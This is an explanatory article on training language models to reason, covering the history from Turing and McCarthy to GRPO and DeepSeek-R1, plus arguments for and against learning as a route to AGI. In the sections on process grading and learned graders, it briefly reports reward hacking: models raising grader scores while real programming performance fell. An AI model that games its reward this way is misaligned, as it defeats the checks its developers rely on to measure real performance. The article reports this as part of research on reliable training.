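# The "learning to reason" approach to artificial general intelligence and its critics

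## What it means to learn to reason, and where the idea came from

Learning to reason is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) that seeks general reasoning from training alone, without hand-coded rules of reasoning. Researchers today mainly apply it to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Since 2024, the leading AI laboratories have added a stage of training in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Many researchers expect this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, though definitions differ.

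The expectation has some basis. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across many domains. Its example was GPT-4, which later language models have far surpassed. Critics doubt that more training of this kind will reach AGI. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that the obstacle is missing theory and that larger datasets will not remove it. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) attribute AI systems' faulty deductions to statistical learning itself, which aims at good performance over a distribution of problems, whereas sound deduction has to be right on every input. Others object that training uses only some of the kinds of evidence a general reasoner can use, or that it selects from a range of explanatory models (descriptions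 of how some part of the world works) that the system's design fixes in advance.

### Reasoning

Reaction Wheel's *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* quotes a scene from Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Sign of Four* (1890) in which Sherlock Holmes notices reddish earth on Dr Watson's shoe. Workmen have dug up the pavement outside the Wigmore Street post office, and Holmes knows of no other earth of that colour nearby. He concludes that Watson has been to the post office.

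The scene contains a rule (people who go into that post office get red earth on their shoes), a case (Watson went in) and a result (Watson has red earth on his shoe). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, and if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Induction infers the rule from cases and results. Someone who sees forty customers come out with red earth on their shoes might conclude that every customer does, but the next one might step over the mud. Holmes uses inference to the best explanation, which philosophers also call abduction, to infer the case from the rule and the result. This can fail too, since Watson might have lent someone the shoes. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, credits this scheme to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who obtained induction and abduction from deduction by swapping the conclusion with one of the premises.

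Computer scientists often use "reasoning" to mean only deduction and call induction "learning". Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, express the contrast in symbols, where T ⊢ φ means that the conclusion φ follows from the general statements T. Deduction means finding φ given T, and induction means finding a T from which all the observations φ₁, …, φₙ follow.

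Deduction can be hard even when the conclusion is already implicit in the premises, because knowing which rule to apply next is harder than applying it. The quadratic formula follows from the ordinary rules of algebra, but for a long time nobody had it. For this reason, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects a question to its answer, a view they find already in John Locke. In their formal version, a reasoner starts from a problem x and passes through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, until a test H(x, sₖ) is true. Each choice of step depends on the state before it, and the number of steps k depends on the problem, so a procedure that always takes exactly three steps does not count as reasoning.

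Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways of getting an answer right, memorization and what they call comprehension. A widely used test for language models asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and answering "appeal to ignorance" requires having memorized the term. Comprehension works by association. Asked where Sammy should go to be where the people are, a system can pick "populated areas" because the words belong together. Whether a question requires reasoning can also depend on practice. Someone who has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand may solve the next by habit. A correct answer therefore doesn't show how the system reached it, and much of the later argument about language models concerns this problem.

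### Learning

The standard mathematical picture of learning comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who explained it using flowers in the 2019 Strachey Lecture at Oxford. A learner sees flowers labelled by species and has to classify new ones. To do this, it chooses a function, called its hypothesis, from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class. Valiant stressed that the hypothesis will make some errors in any world rich enough to be interesting. The learner succeeds if its errors fall reasonably fast as it gets more examples and computing time.

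The number of examples a learner needs depends on the size of the hypothesis class. Suppose the class has N members, one of them correct, and the learner picks any member that fits all m examples. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of flowers fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one such hypothesis fits them all is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^m. With a million hypotheses and ε at 1%, about 1,850 examples bring that chance below 1%. With a trillion hypotheses, it takes about 3,250. But if the class contains every possible function, no number of examples helps the learner classify a flower it has not seen, because with two species to choose from, the functions that fit the examples are split evenly between them.

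A learner has to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well, and whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. For example, the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 8 is 16 if each number is double the last, but the formula n² − n + 2 fits the same three numbers and gives 14. A learner that answers 16 has a bias towards doubling.

Valiant assumes nothing about which flowers are common, but he requires the test flowers to come from the same distribution as the training flowers. Someone who learns from the flowers around Oxford has no guarantee of doing well in China, where the same species may grow in different proportions. Test problems that come from a different distribution than the training problems are called out of distribution. Reasoning is supposed to work on these too, because a valid deduction is valid everywhere.

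In a language model, the hypothesis class consists of all the functions that the network can compute as its adjustable numbers vary. Such networks have far too many settings for the simple count above to be useful, so what they learn depends heavily on their inductive bias, which nobody has fully described. Training on text changes the numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. This stage produces a base model, which has not yet been trained by reward. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, treat next-word prediction as the usual first stage and suspect that it ties a language model's reasoning too closely to its knowledge.

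### Teaching a machine or telling it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. Part of the education would use reward and punishment signals to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing also considered building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine from the start, but treated this as one option among several.

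In *Programs with Common Sense*, a talk given at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published the next year, John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker. McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. Its users would state facts, and the program would deduce what followed. In McCarthy's example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given statements about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about what walking and driving achieve, the program should deduce that the person can walk to the car and drive to the airport. McCarthy also wanted programs that learn from experience, but he held that a program can learn only what it could also be told, so the language for stating facts and the rules for drawing conclusions from them came before learning.

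For about three decades most work on reasoning in AI followed McCarthy's order, with some success. By 1987, according to Reaction Wheel, a program that used hand-written rules to configure computer orders had reportedly saved the manufacturer DEC some $40 million over five years. But experts had to supply the rules, which was slow and expensive, and the number of possible chains of deduction grew explosively with the number of facts. The approach also handled exceptions and noisy data poorly.

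According to Wang, learning did not solve the problem because "learning" and "reasoning" had come to mean separate things. Aristotle and George Boole had meant their logics to describe good thinking in general. Gottlob Frege, and later Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, wanted a secure foundation for mathematics, and after them the standard example of reasoning was proving a theorem. This excluded induction and abduction, which can lead from true premises to false conclusions. AI researchers adopted this idea of reasoning, and many of their first reasoning programs were theorem provers.

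The meaning of "learning" narrowed in a different way. In psychology it had covered any lasting change that comes from experience, but in computer science it came to mean an algorithm that takes in data and produces another algorithm, which then does the work. Such a system has separate training and working phases, which people do not. Machine learning also grew apart from the rest of AI. Pat Langley, who helped launch the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986, recalled in a passage that Reaction Wheel quotes that the subject then still counted as a branch of AI, but that by 2000 many of its researchers saw it as a field of their own. In the 2019 lecture, Valiant recalled "learning deniers" from thirty or forty years earlier, who thought intelligence was all reasoning, and said there were now "reasoning deniers".

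### Putting the two together again

Roni Khardon and Dan Roth made the most direct attempt to reunite learning and reasoning, and they named the approach. The usual plan had been for one program to learn a description of the world, such as a set of logical rules W, and for another to decide whether a query α follows from W. The second program has the harder job. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible situations, more than a million when n is 20, and α follows only if it holds in every situation that W allows. No known method can settle this for arbitrary rules in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

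Khardon and Roth (1997), in *Learning to reason*, changed the measure of success by judging a learner only on its answers to queries. Before the queries begin, the learner has a grace period in which it can observe the world and store whatever it finds useful. It need not produce the rules of W in any form.

To see why this helps, suppose that the learner stores 500 situations it has observed. It checks a query against each of them and answers yes if the query holds in all 500. Each check is easy. By the same calculation as for the flowers, a query that fails in more than one situation in a hundred has at most a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.7%, of passing all 500 checks. The answer is therefore probably right about what is nearly always true in the learner's surroundings, but it is not a proof. Exact answers require more than a random sample. For some families of worlds and queries, a small,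 well-chosen set of situations is enough, roughly because all the other possible situations can be built from those few in ways that keep the query true. Khardon and Roth found efficient algorithms of this kind for worlds where no efficient way of reasoning from the written rules exists, and another for a kind of world whose rules nobody knew how to learn efficiently.

The written description passed from learning to reasoning had made the problem intractable. Juba (2016), working on how programs can learn to plan, cites Khardon and Roth for the general lesson that splitting a task in this way can make it intractable even when the task as a whole has an efficient solution. Their approach is still some way short of a general reasoner. Its guarantees hold only for a range of queries that the designer chooses beforehand. When the learner sees each situation only in part, as in *Learning to Reason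 with a Restricted View* (Khardon and Roth, 1999), there is also a trade-off between what it can learn, how much help it gets from its environment and which queries it is sure to answer correctly.

Valiant kept the rules and had the machine learn them. *Robust logics*, published in 2000, describes a simple logic with learnable rules and an efficient procedure for drawing conclusions from them, and proves polynomial bounds on the resources and error involved in both learning and reasoning. In the lecture Valiant described the intended system as tens of thousands of separately learned predictors, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. They act on a small working memory, the "mind's eye", which holds the few things under consideration. If one predictor recognises a dog there, another can use that to predict a bone. Words such as "all" and "some" refer only to the contents of this memory,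 so the system doesn't have to check a rule against the whole universe, and it keeps working when its rules contradict one another. Its conclusions are correspondingly weaker. Belle and Juba, who build on Valiant's work in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, note that its standard of validity falls short of classical entailment, the strict sense in which a conclusion follows from premises.

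Léon Bottou questioned whether there was a gap to bridge. His *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011) begins with the problem of naming people in photographs when few of the photographs are labelled with names. Examples are much easier to get for a related task, telling whether two faces belong to the same person, because two faces in one picture usually belong to different people and faces in successive frames of a video usually belong to the same one. So an engineer trains one module to summarise a face and another to compare two summaries. The engineer then joins the first module to a new one that outputs names, and trains the combination on the few labelled photographs.

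Bottou defines reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question", so he counts this joining as a rudimentary form of it. Logical and probabilistic inference also fit the definition, but with richer operations. Researchers could therefore start with trainable modules and enrich the ways of combining them, without having to attach a learning system to a theorem prover. The definition is broad enough that Bottou accepts astrology as a reasoning system, though one unlikely to predict anything. The face recogniser would fail the stricter test of Nwadike and colleagues because it follows the same steps for every photograph and does no searching.

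Wang reports that toward the end of the 2010s, the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) led many researchers to treat reasoning more simply, as another mapping from inputs to outputs that a network could learn. Valiant was sceptical and proposed a test in which a machine had to supply a word deleted from a newspaper headline. Valiant guessed that a network trained on a billion sentences from the web would easily fill in what pet owners lavish attention on in the Year of the Dog. It would have more trouble filling in what China was buying up around the world to become a maritime power (the answer was seaport terminals), because that probably took some reasoning.

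Language models train on a task very close to supplying missing words. By 2022 they did it well enough to answer questions on almost any subject, and researchers found that they solved more multi-step problems when they wrote out the intermediate steps first. Valiant's system had a procedure for chaining rules before any learning began, and in Bottou's example an engineer decided which modules to join. A language model has no such built-in part, so if it reasons, it must have learned in training how to choose each step and when to stop. This raises the question of whether a system can learn reasoning itself from examples.

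## How language models are trained to reason

By learning to predict text, a base model gains broad knowledge and some skill at writing out solutions. Training by reward then builds on that skill. Researchers developed this second stage between 2022 and 2025, largely by finding that they could do without things they had thought necessary, such as human-written solutions.

### Predicting text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Pretraining improves these probabilities by training the model on text.

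One such network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion adjustable numbers, uses 37 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the text came from web pages and e-books and included a great deal of mathematics and code. They think this is why the base model could already write plausible attempts at hard problems, which later training could then sort into good and bad. Some of the web pages also contained answers produced by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose.

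### Writing out the steps

In 2022 researchers got language models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering a question. They did this without changing the network, by showing the model a few worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) treats this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, as the start of the recent surge of research on reasoning in language models.

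Goodman (2024), in *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, a talk at MIT, described an experiment on why writing more might help a system that only predicts text. Goodman's group made up a world of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others, and trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) on lists of their values. Some lists covered all 100 variables, while others covered only one variable and its near neighbours. The network then estimated how likely one variable was to be true given the value of another, either immediately or after filling in other variables that it selected itself. Filling in other variables first made the estimates more accurate, but only when the training lists had been limited to a variable and its near neighbours.

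With local lists, two distant variables rarely or never appear together, so the network has little direct evidence about how they are related. It can still infer one from the other by working through a series of neighbours. Goodman's group also proved that these intermediate steps always help when the variables form a simple chain. The proof assumes only a sufficiently good predictor, which need not be a transformer. Much ordinary text is similarly patchy. One page may give the street a post office is in and another may list the streets workmen have dug up, with no page connecting the two.

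Unlike people, language models at this time rarely backtracked in the chains they wrote. Someone playing the game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from a few given numbers, tries one approach, notices that it fails and goes back. Goodman thought the most promising explanation for the difference was that people seldom publish their false starts, so the training text contained few examples of backtracking.

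### Retraining on successful attempts

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a language model on its own chains of thought. It starts with problems whose answers are known, but people don't have to write out the steps for each one. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem, and a program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer. The model then trains on the remaining attempts as if they were ordinary text. The improved model tries the problems again, and the cycle repeats.

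The filter is simple enough that DeepSeek still used it in 2025. For one stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, the company sampled several attempts at each problem and kept the correct ones, collecting about 600,000 examples. But the filter discards failed attempts, which contain information about what to avoid, and keeps attempts that reached the right answer by luck.

### Grading answers and grading steps

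Outcome reward models are networks trained to judge a solution by its final answer, while process reward models are trained to judge the steps that led to it. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. A grader that looks only at the answer accepts this solution, while one that checks the steps should reject it. Ke and colleagues note that judging the quality of reasoning is hard even for people.

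Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried process grading and gave it up. They found it difficult to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and collecting enough labels from people was impractical. Process grading also led to reward hacking, in which a language model finds ways to score well with the grader without doing the task better. They also tried a tree search like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a second network scores partial solutions and the search follows the promising ones. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and they could not train a scoring network good enough to guide the search. They added that their failures did not prove either method unworkable.

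Training worked when a fixed rule judged the end of each attempt. For mathematics, the language model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a computer ran the code on a set of tests. This kind of check ignores the steps, so it accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. However, it takes little computation and is much harder for a language model to exploit than a learned grader is.

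### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

OpenAI was the first to show how much rewards could improve reasoning. On September 12, 2024, it announced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12% on average. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one failed. Goodman, who had earlier found backtracking missing, noted a few weeks later that it was now common. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

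Researchers now call the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its aim takes one line to state. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives it in essentially this form:

J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The average E runs over problems q from the training set, which have known answers y, and over the attempts o that the language model writes for each problem. The reward R(o, y) is 1 if the attempt's final answer matches y and 0 if it does not. If a training set had just two problems, and the language model solved one 80% of the time and the other 10% of the time, J would be 0.45. Training adjusts θ to increase J. J is an average over a set of problems, like the measure of success in Valiant's picture of learning.

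To raise J, the training program has to know in which direction to move each number. A standard result in reinforcement learning answers this:

∇J(θ) = E[R(o, y) ∇log π(o | q)]

π(o | q) is the probability that the language model writes attempt o given problem q, and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The program can therefore sample some attempts and make each one more probable in proportion to its reward. Wrong attempts have a reward of 0, so this amounts to training on the right ones, which is close to what STaR does.

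The estimate is noisy because it depends on which attempts are sampled. Subtracting a baseline from every reward reduces the noise without changing the average direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the attempt. It also gives wrong attempts a negative weight, so they now contribute to the estimate. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the language model, which predicts the final reward from a partial attempt. Guo and colleagues point out that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the language model may later take back what it has written.

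### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not need the second network. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) The language model attempts the same problem several times, and the average reward across this group of attempts serves as the baseline.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, for a right attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, for a wrong one. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero.

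| Right attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push upward, and a rare failure a strong push downward.

The program applies each attempt's advantage to every token in it. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making the attempt more likely means making each token more likely in the place where it occurred. In the example, the update raises the probability of every token in the two right attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers that of every token in the six wrong ones, with a weight of 0.58. Suppose that both right attempts and one wrong attempt start by factoring an equation, and the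 other five start differently. Ignoring adjustments for length, the net weight on factoring is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, and the combined weight on the other openings is about −2.9. The language model therefore becomes a little more likely to start by factoring.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains a mistake that the language model later fixed, the update also makes that mistake more likely. Training distinguishes useful steps from useless ones only across many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in attempts that succeed.

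GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability. With a commonly used limit of 20%, if a token starts at a probability of 0.30, GRPO stops pushing it up once it passes 0.36 in a right attempt, and stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.24 in a wrong one. Many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the language model. Others leave it out to allow more exploration, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does.

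If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a language model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts all succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, this is about 10% for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and finds that a model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight.

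They also proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the update, so a group split evenly between right and wrong attempts produces the largest one. Hard problems need larger groups. Reaching 95% of the update size that unlimited attempts would give takes 11 attempts on a problem that the language model solves half the time, and 69 on one that it solves 5% of the time. A popular variant called DAPO discards groups in which the attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still can't learn from a problem that it never solves. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

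### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a test of this method in which it applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training the model on human-written solutions. The company's researchers suspected that such solutions might hold a model back, since they often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them. The researchers used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for following the format, but none for any particular way of reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question.

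The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Its accuracy on the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems rose from about 55% to about 90%. Training took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000. These figures exclude the much larger job of training the base model.

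The answers also grew steadily longer, until the language model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The answers probably grew because attempts in which the model went back to check its work were right more often, so the tokens that began a check became more probable. DeepSeek did, however, double the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped.

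There are two other possible explanations for the scores. First, the language model might have seen the test questions in pretraining. DeepSeek removed text that shared runs of ten words or symbols with them, but this does not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after training, and the later DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of its problems. Second, the base model might have picked up its habits of reflection from answers by OpenAI's models on the web. So the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small language model released in August 2024, before o1 existed. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the version that its makers had trained to follow instructions. The reward evidently worked without o1's chains of thought to learn from, though it only raised a low score to a modest one.

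DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples that people and another language model had rewritten in a conversational style. A version trained only on these scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. Training on a further 800,000 examples, about three quarters of them reasoning, and a last round of reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%, about level with o1. Some of the human-sounding style of R1's reasoning therefore comes from choices that DeepSeek made for its users, as Guo and colleagues warn.

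The same 800,000 examples were useful for training smaller language models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after learning to imitate them, while the same base model scored only 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning. For a small model, imitating a stronger one worked better than learning by trial and error and took less computation.

### Buying accuracy with computing at answer time

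A language model trained in this way can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 100 tokens to answer 1 + 1. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simpler ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them, while GPT-4o averaged 711 and solved 24.7%.

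OpenAI had reported the same pattern for o1, whose accuracy on the AIME rose fairly smoothly with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of computing it used to answer. OpenAI's charts plot computing on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the last.

Another way to use computing power is to have a model make many separate attempts at a problem and choose among them. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. For GPT-4o, a vote over 64 attempts raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting helps when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many answers, the vote will almost always be right. If it is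 right 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, voting lowers its chance of being right. Guo and colleagues add that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a model can correct earlier steps within a long chain of thought.

Making more attempts is useful only if something can pick out the good ones. In 64 attempts, DeepSeek-R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once, but a majority vote among the attempts solved 86.7%. The gap can be much wider in programming. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the submissions with tests and a scoring function earned 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that choosing at random would have earned 156. But the model could write better programs than it could identify. With 10,000 submissions per problem, which left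 the selection to the contest's grader, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

### Tools, longer tasks and learned graders

Over the next year and a half, the published method changed less than its uses did. In July 2026 Bay and Yearick still described GRPO as the workhorse of this kind of training. Much of the new work broadened what counted as an attempt.

DeepSeek-R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine, and its makers expected that to be easy to fix. To use a tool, a language model writes a request, such as a piece of code. Another program carries out the request, and the result is added to the text before the language model continues. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both train language models to solve mathematics problems with tools, and compute advantages by the same group formula. The formula works the same way whether an attempt contains only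 reasoning or also calls to other programs. OpenAI had already gone beyond mathematics with Deep Research, a system it released in February 2025 to collect and combine information from across the web. According to Ke and colleagues, OpenAI trained it on real-world tasks that required a web browser and the programming language Python.

Longer tasks make the reward slower and less informative. An agent, a system that acts through tools over many steps, may do a lot of work before it gets any feedback on whether it has succeeded, and GRPO then gives the same advantage to every token it produced. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a method that avoids this delay by comparing the language model's fix for a piece of software with the fix that programmers made. The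 trained model solved 41.0% of a human-verified set of real software problems, the best result at the time for a model of its size. The comparison is quick, but it may give too little credit to a good fix that looks different from the programmers' fix.

Others have tried to focus training on the decisions that matter most. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* starts from evidence that a few tokens often decide whether an attempt succeeds. Its method uses a language model already trained with reinforcement learning to guide the training of another. When the model being trained picks a token to which the guide gives a much lower probability, the guide replaces it. This happens in only one of every 16 attempts, during the first 60 training steps. The method did better than DAPO alone on two base models.

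Essays, advice and much else that people want from AI have no single correct answer to check against, so laboratories use learned graders. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which of the two another language model would judge more helpful. It used this grader only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the grader's scores kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, suggests that learned rewards worked at that point only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid. Graders do better when they have a reference answer. Guo and colleagues found that a language model could use one to judge short answers reliably, but that this did not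 generalize well to long pieces of writing.

### What people still supply

No one tells DeepSeek-R1-Zero how to solve a problem, but the training still depends on several things that people provide.

The first is text, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the base model sometimes makes, and the model learns to make them from what people have written. DeepSeek's early experiments with small general-purpose language models of 7 and 16 billion adjustable numbers failed. The models' answers grew longer but repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model has to be large enough. The success of Qwen2-Math-7B, which is equally small but specialises in mathematics, suggests that the right text can partly make up for a model's small size.

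People also choose the problems a model trains on. For R1, DeepSeek gathered about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, each with a way to check the answer. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them automatically.

Building the checkers also takes work. The programming contests did not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had a language model write new ones. It then used correct programs by human contestants to remove faulty tests, and incorrect programs to find tests that caught mistakes.

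Engineers choose the network's structure, the rule for updating it, the number of attempts it makes at each problem and the maximum length of its chain of thought. These choices, together with the training text, determine which ways of reasoning the model can learn. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a checker can grade effectively, however complex the task. They regard tasks without a reliable checker as an open problem.

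## The case that learning is enough

Besides DeepSeek's results, supporters of learning to reason point to the history of AI, in which general methods have repeatedly outperformed systems built on hand-coded knowledge, and to the problems that language models have solved since 2025. Some also argue that reward could in principle produce every ability that counts as intelligence.

### The bitter lesson

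The best-known historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power work best in the end. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this usually helps within the span of one project. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a program full of human knowledge is often too complicated to benefit. It stops improving, and a cruder method that uses more computing overtakes it.

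The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a deep search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

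Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so engineers should build in only the methods for discovering them. McCarthy held the opposite view, that a program must be able to accept facts before it can learn them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved without human-written solutions, fits Sutton's pattern well.

The essay has limits as evidence. Sutton covers four fields, all picked after the outcome was known, and does not say how much computing any further ability would take. He also credits both search and learning, and notes that learning did not play a big part in the 1997 chess victory. The history therefore supports general methods, of which learning is one. Even the vision networks contain some human knowledge. They use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image, because people already knew that a cat in the left corner looks like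 a cat in the right. Sutton has since criticised language models as well.

### Whether reward is enough

Two years later Sutton joined David Silver and others in a bolder proposal, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They start from the standard picture of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment then produces the next observation. Each observation includes a number, the reward, and the agent aims to maximize its total reward. They hypothesize that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving this single aim.

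The argument depends on the environment being complicated. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, climb, plan where to store food, remember the location and mislead other squirrels about it. Silver and colleagues think almost any reward would be enough. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

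Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that such an agent could be built by having it learn through trial and error. In a rich enough environment, it should in practice acquire whatever abilities it repeatedly needs there, and this would be a complete route to AGI. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames together, although earlier researchers had studied them as separate problems, and it discovered new openings. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills in chess. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments.

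In his reply, *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

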